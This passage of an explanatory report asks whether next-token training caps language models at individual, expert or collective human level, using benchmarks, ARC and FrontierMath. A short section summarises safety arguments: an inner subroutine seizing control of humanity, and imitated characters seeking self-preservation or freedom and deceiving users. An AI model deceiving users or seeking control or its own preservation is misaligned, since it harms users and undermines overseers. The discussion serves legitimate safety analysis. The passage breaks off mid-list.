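# Which human level could cap a language model: the individual, the expert or the collective

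## Next-token prediction and the idea of a human-level cap

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model by feeding an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, through a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units. They adjust the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, until the network is good at guessing what comes next. Some people argue that a model trained this way cannot become more capable than the humans whose writing it learned from. In this report, a cap is a supposed limit on a model's ability that results from how developers trained it.

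The argument is short and sounds almost self-evident, but it depends on a particular picture of training, so training is worth examining in some detail.

### Guessing the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as a running example. Given these five words, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With the textbook's toy vocabulary of four words, the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

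Training compares this guess with what the author actually wrote. The author was Douglas Adams, and his next word was "all". The penalty for the guess, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

loss = −log p(true next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82. If Adams had written "that", the same prediction would have given a loss of about 2.53, and a model that was certain of the right word would have had a loss of zero. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The procedure repeats for the next word, always continuing from the author's real words and not from the model's guess. It does this over a great deal of text. Dolma, for example, an open collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers,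 code, books, encyclopaedias and social media.

Nobody marks this text as right or wrong. "All" is the correct answer because Adams wrote it, and if a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, that date is the correct answer too. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, nothing in this kind of training enforces truth.

Writers also disagree with each other, and the loss settles disagreements in a specific way. Suppose seven writers in ten continue a sentence one way and three in ten another way. The lowest average loss then goes to a model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write this target as a mixture of all the sources:

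f̄(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) · fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that source i continues the text x with y, and g(i|x) is the probability that x came from source i. The second factor weights the target toward the sources most likely to have written x, rather than toward an average human. A page that opens with a lemma about elliptic curves probably came from a mathematician, so mathematicians dominate the prediction of how it continues.

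To write new text, the system runs the same step forwards. It picks a token at random according to the probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the phrase, computes fresh probabilities and picks again. Most systems also apply a setting called temperature, a number by which they divide the scores before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin work out its effect on their four words:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
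|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Low temperature makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time. The resulting prose tends to be generic and repetitive, so people usually prefer a higher temperature for writing. In the example of the ten writers, a model gives the minority answer about three times in ten at temperature 1 and almost never near zero, with the same weights. Its score on questions with a right answer therefore depends partly on a setting that someone chooses after training.

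### From base model to deployed system

Developers call this first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which has been trained only on next-token prediction.

In a draft chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint some base-model failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of the text, but neither helps the person asking.

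Developers therefore train the model further, starting with instruction tuning. They show it many instructions, each with a good response, and apply the same next-token loss. The model is still imitating text, but the text is more carefully chosen. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a separate model to predict those preferences, then use it to push the language model towards answers that people would rate highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for being good rather than for matching human text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a rater needs only an opinion about the result, not the knowledge of how to produce it. For example, many people who could not write a decent sonnet can pick the better of two.

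Another variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also removes the raters. The reward depends on whether the output is factually correct, which suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer or run the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 they have increasingly come from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

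*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that are penalized during training for straying from what a purely predictive base model would have produced. If that description is right, predicting human text is all of a base model's training but only part of the training behind a finished product. An argument for a cap that starts from prediction therefore applies directly to base models. Extending it to the systems people use requires the further premise that later training cannot lift a model past whatever limit prediction imposed.

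### The cap argument and why safety researchers care

The simplest argument for a human-level cap is that humans wrote the text and the model copies it, so the model cannot surpass humans.

Versions of the idea of a human-level cap circulated among safety researchers well before chatbots were common. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for getting AI systems to act as their users intend, stated that even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is imitating". It allowed one exception, which is that an imitator may carry out human sequences of actions faster, more reliably and more consistently. This exception is quite large, because in many kinds of work, doing what a competent person does but faster and without mistakes already counts as doing better than the person.

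Five years later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) stated that there was no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the level of the "human(s)" that the model imitates. The bracketed "s" leaves open whether the limit is one person's ability or that of several. The paper also sets a different limit for models that predict humans instead of imitating them. Such a model could in principle predict the writing of people unlike anyone in its training data, such as people who might exist under some stated condition. Its limit would therefore be what any conceivable human could do, which is presumably well above what any actual human has done.

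Not everyone accepts that there is a limit, and the disagreement is about what would cause one. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) notes that AI had caught up with people on many benchmarks largely by learning to predict what people would do, and derives five ways it could exceed human performance. An online essay, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, argues that predicting what people wrote down can require knowing more than they knew. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to the word "copies", arguing that next-token prediction describes how training shaped the model and tells us little about what its internal reasoning looks like.

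The cap is attractive for safety because, if imitation cannot yield more than human ability, a developer who used imitation alone would get a useful system that could not outwit everybody. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a related claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They limit the claim to imitators and think some other types of AI deserve worry.

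Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes it over for its own ends. One objection is that the part of the system that directs attention will seek control over humanity, because good prediction requires decisions about what to attend to, those decisions must serve a goal, and most goals are easier to reach with such control. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing this part does will have had any visible effect outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its own actions would therefore be that they have no outside effects, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

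Strictly, their argument rests on the imitator behaving like a human, not on its being weak, but it still depends on which humans are imitated. No state or army has gained total control over humanity, so the premise holds for organised groups as well as for individuals. But groups have conquered whole countries, which no individual has done alone, so an imitator of what groups can do is less comforting.

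Resembling humans may not make a model safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that humans have goals, so a model that imitates them imitates agents with goals. Many human characters, put in the AI's position, might want to preserve themselves or gain more freedom, and might deceive their users to do it. Operators cannot foresee every context, so they cannot foresee every character the model will imitate. The cap is also a commercial problem. The 2018 research plan treated it as a defect and predicted that imitation would lose out to other training methods in the longer term, though imitators might first serve as research assistants for safety work. Leading developers already add reinforcement learning, so any reassurance from the cap would apply only to systems deliberately left without that training.

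### Which humans?

Abreu and colleagues open with the example of a chatbot that can converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky's work. Has it surpassed humans?

The model can discuss a wider range of subjects than almost any one person. Very few people can hold a conversation on all three subjects, and those who can would probably struggle with a fourth. The model has this range because it learned to predict the writing of many people rather than one. In terms of the mixture formula, a question about ciphers shifts the weight to the people who write about ciphers.

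The example doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a working cryptographer on cryptography alone. The chatbot might or might not spot a flaw in an encryption scheme that the cryptographer had missed, and its ability to discuss Dostoevsky as well is no evidence either way.

Finally, the chatbot can be compared with humanity as a whole. Each fact it can provide about ciphers, treaties and *The Brothers Karamazov* was already known to some human. By this standard it has not surpassed humanity, and being able to discuss three thousand subjects instead of three would not change that.

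The claim that "a language model cannot surpass humans" is false of this chatbot if "humans" means the individual, and undecided if it means the expert. If it means the collective, the example gives no reason to doubt the claim. Two people could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still argue over the claim without noticing that they mean different things by "humans".

The reference level is the human or group of humans against whom we measure a model. The individual level compares the model with one person across the whole range of tasks, the expert level with the best specialist in the relevant field, and the collective level with humanity taken together. "Humanity taken together" needs a more precise definition, since a cryptographer and a lawyer who work on a problem jointly can reach a conclusion that neither had before. Breadth is the number of fields in which a model or a person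 is competent, and depth is how good they are within one field compared with its specialists. The chatbot in the example clearly has breadth, but the example doesn't establish how much depth it has.

Anyone judging a claimed cap should therefore first establish which humans it refers to, and then ask what in the training is supposed to produce it. Tests can compare the model with an individual on breadth, then with an expert on depth. Before comparing it with the collective, it helps to separate what the model has stored from what it can work out on unfamiliar problems, because either could produce a good score on familiar material. Evidence that a model had passed the collective level would be a result that no human had reached. The final step is to check that "humans" meant the same people in the original argument's premises as in its conclusion.

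## Choosing the reference level: one person, the best expert or humanity together

When several people take the same test, "human performance" can refer to several different scores, and a model may score above some of them and below others. Tom Cunningham distinguishes four such scores in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. With his formulas, one can state a reference level exactly.

### Four human scores on one test

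Cunningham's questions have numerical answers. For each question, let a be the correct answer, ā the model's answer and âᵢ the answer of person i, where m people take the test. The model's score is its mean squared error, E[(a − ā)²], where E is the average over all questions. Perfect answers give a score of zero, and one large error raises the score more than several small ones with the same total. The model meets a benchmark if its error is no greater than the corresponding human error in the table.

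| Benchmark | Human error to match | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] |
| Strong | The best person's error | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] |

(Cunningham's printed version of the last formula takes the minimum before squaring, which would select the most negative miss instead of the smallest one.)

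An examiner finds the average person's error by marking everyone's answers and then averaging the marks, but finds the averaged answer's error by averaging the answers first and then marking the result as a single answer. The two "best person" benchmarks also differ only in the order of the steps. The examiner picks one person for the whole test in the strong benchmark, and picks again at every question, after seeing who came closest, in the super-strong one.

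Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem answer two questions. Ana gets the first exactly right and overshoots the second by 4. Ben does the reverse. Cem falls 2 short on both.

| | Miss on question 1 | Miss on question 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Cem | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Averaged answer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Best person on each question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average person's mean squared error is (8 + 8 + 4)/3, or 6.67, and the best person, Cem, has an error of 4. A model with an error of 2 beats both, but loses to the averaged answer (0.44) and to the best person on each question (0). People could cite this test as proof either that the model outperforms humans or that it doesn't.

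Cem has the best total in the group, although he gets neither question right. Ana and Ben each answer one question perfectly but miss the other by so much that their totals are worse than his. On a mixed test, "the best human" may be a steady generalist, even if each question has a specialist who would do better on it.

Cunningham points out that nobody can rank the medium and strong benchmarks in general, despite their names. The reason lies in how averaging works. On any one question,

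(average miss)² = average of the squared misses − variance of the misses

On question 1 the squared misses average 6.67 and the variance is 6.22, which leaves a squared error of 0.44 for the averaged answer. Variance is never negative, so the averaged answer can never do worse than the average person. How much better it does depends on how far people's misses scatter, and here Cem's undershooting offsets the others' overshooting. The best person's error depends instead on whether the group contains anyone good. If Dora, who gets both questions right, replaces Cem, the averaged answer misses by 1.33 each time, for an error of 1.78. Dora's error is zero, so the best person now beats the averaged answer. In the original group, the averaged answer did much better than the best person.

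The averaged answer can beat the best person on each question. If one person's answer is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low, their average is exactly right, while each answer alone has a squared error of 4. Only a few orderings hold for every group: the best person does at least as well as the average person, the best person on each question does at least as well as the best person overall, and the averaged answer does at least as well as the average person.

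Cunningham thinks a model trained to imitate people can easily pass the weak, medium and strong benchmarks by reducing noise and combining expertise. He finds the super-strong benchmark the interesting one because a model that passed it would do better on the test than its makers could have done by always asking the right person.

### Three meanings of "collective"

Two of Cunningham's benchmarks measure a group of people. The averaged answer measures aggregated judgement, which is the vote or average of many people's separate answers. The best person on each question measures pooled knowledge, which is everything that at least one human knows. Pooled knowledge is a demanding standard because the examiner picks the best person with hindsight. To match it, a real group would have to know in advance to trust Ana on question 1.

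Ana, Ben and Cem do not talk to each other in either case. Suppose they get a third question, about what a lorry weighs without its two crates. All three know that it weighs 15 tonnes with both. Ana once weighed it without the first crate and got 12 tonnes, and Ben once weighed it without the second and got 11. If each of them ignores any crate whose weight they cannot work out, Ana answers 12, Ben 11 and Cem 15. The crates weigh 3 and 4 tonnes, so the correct answer is 8. Ben, who is closest, misses by 3, and the average of the three answers misses by 4.67. Ana and Ben could quickly work out the correct answer by sharing their measurements.

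Taking the best person on each question now gives a mean squared error of 3 over the three questions. Ana and Ben can reach zero by working together, if they also know whom to trust on the first two questions. This is a small example of organised work, the third meaning of "collective", in which people divide labour, check each other and build on each other's results over time. None of the four benchmarks accounts for what people can achieve this way.

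In Cunningham's algebraic version of the lorry example, two people each learn a different one of two unknown quantities, and a new question depends on both. Neither person can answer it, but a computer that learns from both people's records can. Abreu and colleagues use chains of two facts, where one specialist knows the first and another knows the second. They list three ways a group can outdo its members: voting, sending each question to the right specialist, and combining what the specialists know. Their list largely matches the three meanings of "collective", except that organised work can also gather new knowledge, as a team could have done by weighing the lorry if Ben never had.

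The gap between one person and a group can be large on real tests. In ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles made of coloured grids, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set and together solved every puzzle. For the harder second edition, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but that the average success rate per puzzle was 75% of human attempts. "Human level" on that test could therefore mean 75% or 100%. The 100% is partly a product of the design, since the team threw out candidate puzzles that fewer than two people could solve.

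*ARCANA* (2026), a test of abstraction and analogy, shows a similar gap without the filter. Its human participants averaged about 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. The researchers kept the eight tasks that fewer than two participants solved. One of these depended on Kepler's second law, which describes how a planet's speed changes along its orbit, and one participant in six knew it.

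Pooled knowledge grows with the number of people asked, so a group's score means little without the group's size. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of ordinary internet users on the original ARC puzzles, 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver. About ten people tried each puzzle, with three attempts each, and the researchers expected the figure to rise if a thousand people tried each one.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which people did work together. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, attempted 23 problems of the kind found in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a strong model at the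 time but long since overtaken, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. The margins were tiny because there were so few problems; 22% is five problems and 26% is six.

The 35% is the pooled result of eight separate teams, forty mathematicians in all, that never spoke to each other. Nobody measured what all forty would have achieved as one team, with time to divide up the problems and check each other's work. Researchers can compute pooled knowledge and aggregated judgement from existing answers, but they have to organise a group to measure what it can do by working together, which may be why benchmark reports so seldom include this measurement.

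### What "transcendence" compares

A term from the research literature sounds as if it settles the matter, and it needs some care. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, say that a model transcends its sources when

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

f̂ is the trained model, and fᵢ is source i, one of the experts who produced the training data. R is the average reward over a chosen set of test questions. The right-hand side is the reward of the best single source. If the reward is minus the squared error, the condition is Cunningham's strong benchmark with a strict inequality.

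If the model with an error of 2 had learned from Ana, Ben and Cem, it would have transcended them, because it beats Cem, the best of the three. It would still lose to the plain average of their answers. Transcendence in this sense shows that a model outperforms every individual it learned from, but not how it compares with any version of the group.

The result also depends on how broad the test is. Ana already answers question 1 perfectly, so a model can transcend her only if the test also includes question 2. Likewise, the chatbot that can discuss cryptography, law and Dostoevsky faces a much stronger best human on a test of cryptography alone than on a test of all three. The same inequality therefore compares the model with an individual when the test is broad, and with an expert when the test is narrow and the experts are among the sources.

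Zhang and colleagues call a model transcendent if it outperforms everyone who produced its training data, but those people need not include anyone outstanding. Their chess model outplayed the weak players it had learned from, so it counts as transcendent, though it was nowhere near grandmaster level. They write that the effect they studied, the cancelling out of errors, offers no evidence that a model could produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's ability. A reader who meets the word "transcendence" in an argument about superhuman AI should check who produced the training data.

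### Time, tools, cost and copies

Organised work takes time, so a benchmark for it has to specify how much. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, does this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system as versatile as a person, and Ngo prefers to treat it as a matter of degree. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most white-collar tasks, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-month AGI can also found a startup and make scientific discoveries.

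He chooses experts because most people have almost no experience with most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess or programming would mean beating people who can't really play or program.

For performance beyond that, Ngo adds a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outdoes all of humanity cooperating for a year. This is the clearest available statement of the collective level as organised work. It is a far stricter standard than beating the average answer of eight billion people, or even the best person on each question.

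A t-AGI has to beat most experts, but a (t,1)-AGI has to beat any single human, including the best in the world. This change from "most" to "any" is easy to miss, and it may matter as much as adding people.

One reader objected that the time limit doesn't count years of preparation. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over decades, and a grandmaster can judge a chess position just as fast. The reader suggested that the human should start out knowing only things that the internet states many times over. Ngo replied that questions about one expert's private research are hand-picked and so unfair. Another reader noted that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year, so a one-year limit excludes learning a profession. Ngo holds that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's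 last theorem, almost always break down into shorter pieces. The framework is still usable despite both objections, but they show that "an expert with one hour" is an incomplete description of the human side.

Ngo defines the machine's side of the comparison even more loosely. He limits the humans' time but not the AI's, and he deliberately sets aside how many copies of the system run. He suggests that a principled version would count the fraction of the world's computing power that the system uses. He expects this to matter little, because a system that can do a task at all can usually do it with a negligible share of that power.

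That may hold in the long run, but on particular tests the resources have made a large difference. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original ARC puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A later public version scored 53% at its medium setting. They paid the human testers of the second edition of the test $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. The testers made about 26 attempts per session, so a human attempt cost under $10. Whether o3 had reached human level therefore depended on whether the humans would also have been allowed $20,000 per puzzle.

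The mathematics competition raises the same problem with time and repeated attempts. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, while o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks the humans might have done substantially better with more time. The participants could search the internet and write code, but they could not consult AI tools or anyone outside their team. The pooled human score of 35% allowed eight attempts at each problem, whereas the model had one.

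Machines benefit from pooling as well. In the first public ARC contest, in 2020, the best single program solved 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program. Anyone who pools human scores should therefore also allow the model several runs or explain why not. In practice, several runs are useful only if someone can tell which one produced the right answer. A computer can often check this in mathematics and programming, but usually not for a legal opinion.

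Copies can also cooperate, so a cap that held each copy of a model to the level of one competent person or expert would not necessarily hold a group of copies to that level. Ten thousand competent people dividing up a project can do more than one of them could alone. How well copies cooperate is an empirical question, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would make them worse at checking each other than a varied group of people.

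Test designers also have to decide what to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the "upper-median best human action count". If that count is 10 for some level and the AI system finishes the level in 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If the test counted only completed levels, the system would match the human.

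### Is there a single human level at all?

Some philosophers doubt that a phrase like "human level" refers to anything, however carefully someone specifies the humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that intelligence forms a single scale. They quote Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which puts one person and humanity as a whole on such a scale by describing a machine that first reaches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and then surpasses it.

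They start by defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless kinds of goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. A formula could combine scores on many tasks and give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible formula would give a very different number. The same problem applies to humans, who are superb at seeing and grasping objects but poor at long arithmetic, so whether they have high general intelligence depends on how each task is weighted.

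They call AI a "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike ours. They expect this even within a single domain, with remarkable insight next to mistakes that few people would make. This makes the objection more serious for the expert level than it first appears, since "as good as the best cryptographer" may itself average over strengths and gaps within cryptography.

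Other researchers call the same unevenness jaggedness and have tried to measure it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, score a model on each task by its distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to between −3 and +3 so one extreme result can't outweigh the rest. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +1.99 on AIME 2025, a competition paper for strong school mathematicians, and −1.02 on the original ARC puzzles. If human scores follow a bell curve, that puts it in about the top 3% of people on the first test and the bottom 16% on the second. The average of the two scores is 0.49. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores +2.29 and +0.47, which is better on both tests and less uneven.

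The average of 0.49 shows why Chilson and Schwitzgebel are worried. It combines comparisons with two different groups, so it doesn't measure the model against any actual set of humans, although it seems to describe a model half a standard deviation better than people. The mathematics figure uses a group that Morris and colleagues label expert, and the puzzle figure uses the general population. They offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and they advise choosing the reference group to suit the purpose, such as a representative sample of adults for some tasks or expert programmers if the concern is cyberattacks.

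Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single ranking of minds, but they define ability relative to particular goals in particular environments, so people and models can still be compared on a particular task. For example, we can ask whether a model finds more flaws in a given set of encryption schemes than the best cryptographer does, if both have a week and the same software. The human levels then apply to each task separately, and a model can be above the expert on one task and below the average person on another.

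This change affects claims about a cap less than claims about overall intelligence. Saying that a model has reached human level overall requires weighting the tasks. Read strictly, a cap means that this kind of training cannot take a model past the reference humans on any task. A single task on which the model clearly does better is enough to refute that, so testing it requires no weights. If defenders of the cap concede that the model is better on some tasks but maintain that it is not better overall, they need weights again, and the objection applies to their claim too.

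The result of a task-by-task comparison can depend on how narrowly each task is defined. A task could mean all of cryptography or only breaking a particular family of ciphers. The narrower the task, the more specialised its best human, and the harder that person is to beat. If every question counts as a separate task, the expert level becomes Cunningham's super-strong benchmark, the best person on each question. Whoever proposes a comparison should fix the width of the task before seeing the scores, along with the people, the time, the tools, the budget and the number of copies.

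## Finding what is supposed to cause the cap

Anyone who claims that training on human text keeps a model below some human level should be able to name the part of the process responsible. The usual candidates are the task of predicting text, the way a system draws answers from its predictions, and the text itself. These don't all imply the same level, and later reinforcement learning complicates the question.

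### The prediction task

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes the best-known argument that a model can still learn from predicting human text once it is as capable as the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model reads from left to right, so it has to work out the primes from their product. For very large numbers, no publicly known method does that in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

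Suppose a training text contains the line "8633, 89, 97", and each number is one token. A model that can't factor, but has learned that a two-digit prime always comes next, might spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them. Its loss on 89 is −log(1/21), or about 3.04. A model that can factor 8633, and expects the smaller prime first, gives 89 all the probability and has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours factoring, although whoever wrote the line only had to multiply. With larger primes, training would keep favouring better factoring well beyond what any mathematician, or all of them together, could do.

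Yudkowsky finds the same asymmetry in ordinary text. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, whereas a model predicting the results section of their paper has to anticipate the outcome. People make slips without effort, but predicting a particular person's slips requires knowing that person very well. Some passages took hours to write, and the model has to predict each word in a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps. The model also has to predict every author, while each author only has to be one person. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human, and calls this a "naked mathematical truth".

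Commenters on the essay mostly agreed that the task has no ceiling at human level, but several denied that we can learn much about the models from this. One proposed a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder, in a sense, than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who guesses at random still wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of the game doesn't make that result impressive.

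Another commenter pointed out that people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but that doesn't show they can. A model has limited weights, computation per token and training. Within those limits, training will mostly produce the abilities that lower the loss most for the capacity they use, and learning to factor numbers would lower it very little, since only a few web pages contain factored numbers. Yudkowsky himself expected GPT models to fail on large primes. His example therefore removes one supposed cause of a cap but doesn't show that any model has passed the level in question.

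A reviewer who later returned to the essay complained that it proves only that the training task is prediction, but then makes a bolder claim about what the models are. Yudkowsky endorsed a more restrained reading, that training a system on such a task doesn't guarantee it will end up only as competent as a human. So the prediction task cannot justify a cap at the individual, the expert or the collective. A defender of the cap has to find another cause. Limits on model size and computation are one candidate, but they aren't tied to any human level.

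Another comment raises a point that the loss function can't settle. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would write, or it might do that thinking by predicting what a human would write. Suppose someone wants a forecast of how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the next line of the story directly, or it could predict how a careful person would reason about the story step by step and adopt that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for the same reason they work for people. The commenter expected each approach to work better in some respects, because the model has absorbed a lot about how news stories go that no human could put into words, but human reasoning steps are still very useful.

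This matters for the cap because an ability that a model develops to predict people can be of any kind, including kinds no person has, while an ability that consists of copied steps depends on the methods people have written down. Even then, the limit would be closer to the collective level, at what humanity's recorded methods can achieve, than to one person's ability, because a model can combine methods from many writers and apply them for longer than anyone has the patience to. Nobody has shown that current models work mainly one way or the other, and another commenter expected a mixture.

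### How well people predict text

Models overtook people at next-token prediction years ago. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which players read a passage from the web one token at a time and guessed the next one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same material. GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by later standards, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven players who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

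Part of the gap may arise because tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, although they couldn't tell how much of the change was due to tokenisation. They also ran a second game to compare probabilities instead of single guesses. Players saw two candidate tokens, one real and one produced by a small model, and rated how likely each was on an eleven-option scale. People again did worse than small models, but this evidence is weaker because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at estimating probabilities.

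These comparisons are with individuals, but Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a group. On a podcast transcript, an ensemble of 50 people was right 28% of the time and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time. The ensemble's aggregated judgement was no more accurate than individuals were on web text. People working together in an organised way might do much better. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the practically untestable guess that humanity would beat GPT-4 at prediction if each person studied one other person in depth and read everything that person had written.

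A model can write worse prose than most people and still predict prose better than all of them, because writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires a sense of all the plausible ones and how likely each is. Knowing a great many facts also helps with prediction. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo". A reader who never learned that fact, or has forgotten it, has little chance of predicting the word.

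They attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train some models on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also keep the exact wording of a very long text available while they predict its next word, so they have no difficulty when a minor character returns after 300 pages. Since about 2022, models that predict text better have been worse at explaining how long people take to read each word, because the text is more predictable to them than to people.

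A score on this task is therefore poor evidence about reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise argues that models may beat humans at it because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor could still be bad at planning. The result does refute one version of the cap, the claim that a model trained to predict human text can't predict it better than a human can. But people who believe in a cap usually mean that the model's answers can't be better than ours.

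### Sampling faithfully from many sources

Being good at prediction can even make answers worse. If a text comes from someone who is about to make a mistake, an ideal predictor predicts the mistake, and a system that samples from its predictions will write it down. Zhang and colleagues formalize this observation in Proposition 1, which they prove in four steps. In their setting, k sources answer questions, and each is equally likely to have answered any given question.

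1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, so a perfect predictor reproduces the plain average of the sources' probabilities.
2. Sampling an answer from that average has the same effect as picking a source at random and giving that source's answer.
3. Over many questions, the model's score is therefore the average of the sources' scores.
4. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so at least one source scores as well as the model or better.

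In symbols, with f̂ for the model, fᵢ for source i and R for the average reward,

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If one source is right 70% of the time and another 50%, the model is right 60% of the time, which is more often than the weaker source but less often than the stronger one.

A model that learns from a group but samples from its members' answers instead of averaging them gets no benefit from the group's size. A perfect predictor of Ana, Ben and Cem would repeat one of their three answers at random on each question, so its expected squared error would be 6.67, equal to their average individual error. The average of their answers had an error of only 0.44.

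The proof gives more than the proposition states. The proposition only rules out beating the best source, but step 3 puts the model level with the average source. If everything in the proof held for a model trained on the internet, its answers about cryptography would be as good as those of the average internet user, cranks included. That is a much lower cap than most people who talk about one have in mind, and it doesn't fit chatbots that discuss ciphers competently. At least one assumption must fail for them. There are several to choose from:

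- Every source is equally likely to have answered every question. In real text, the question itself shifts the weight towards people who know the subject, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might then surpass every source.
- The system samples from the model's probabilities as they stand. At a low temperature, its answers can be better than any one source's.
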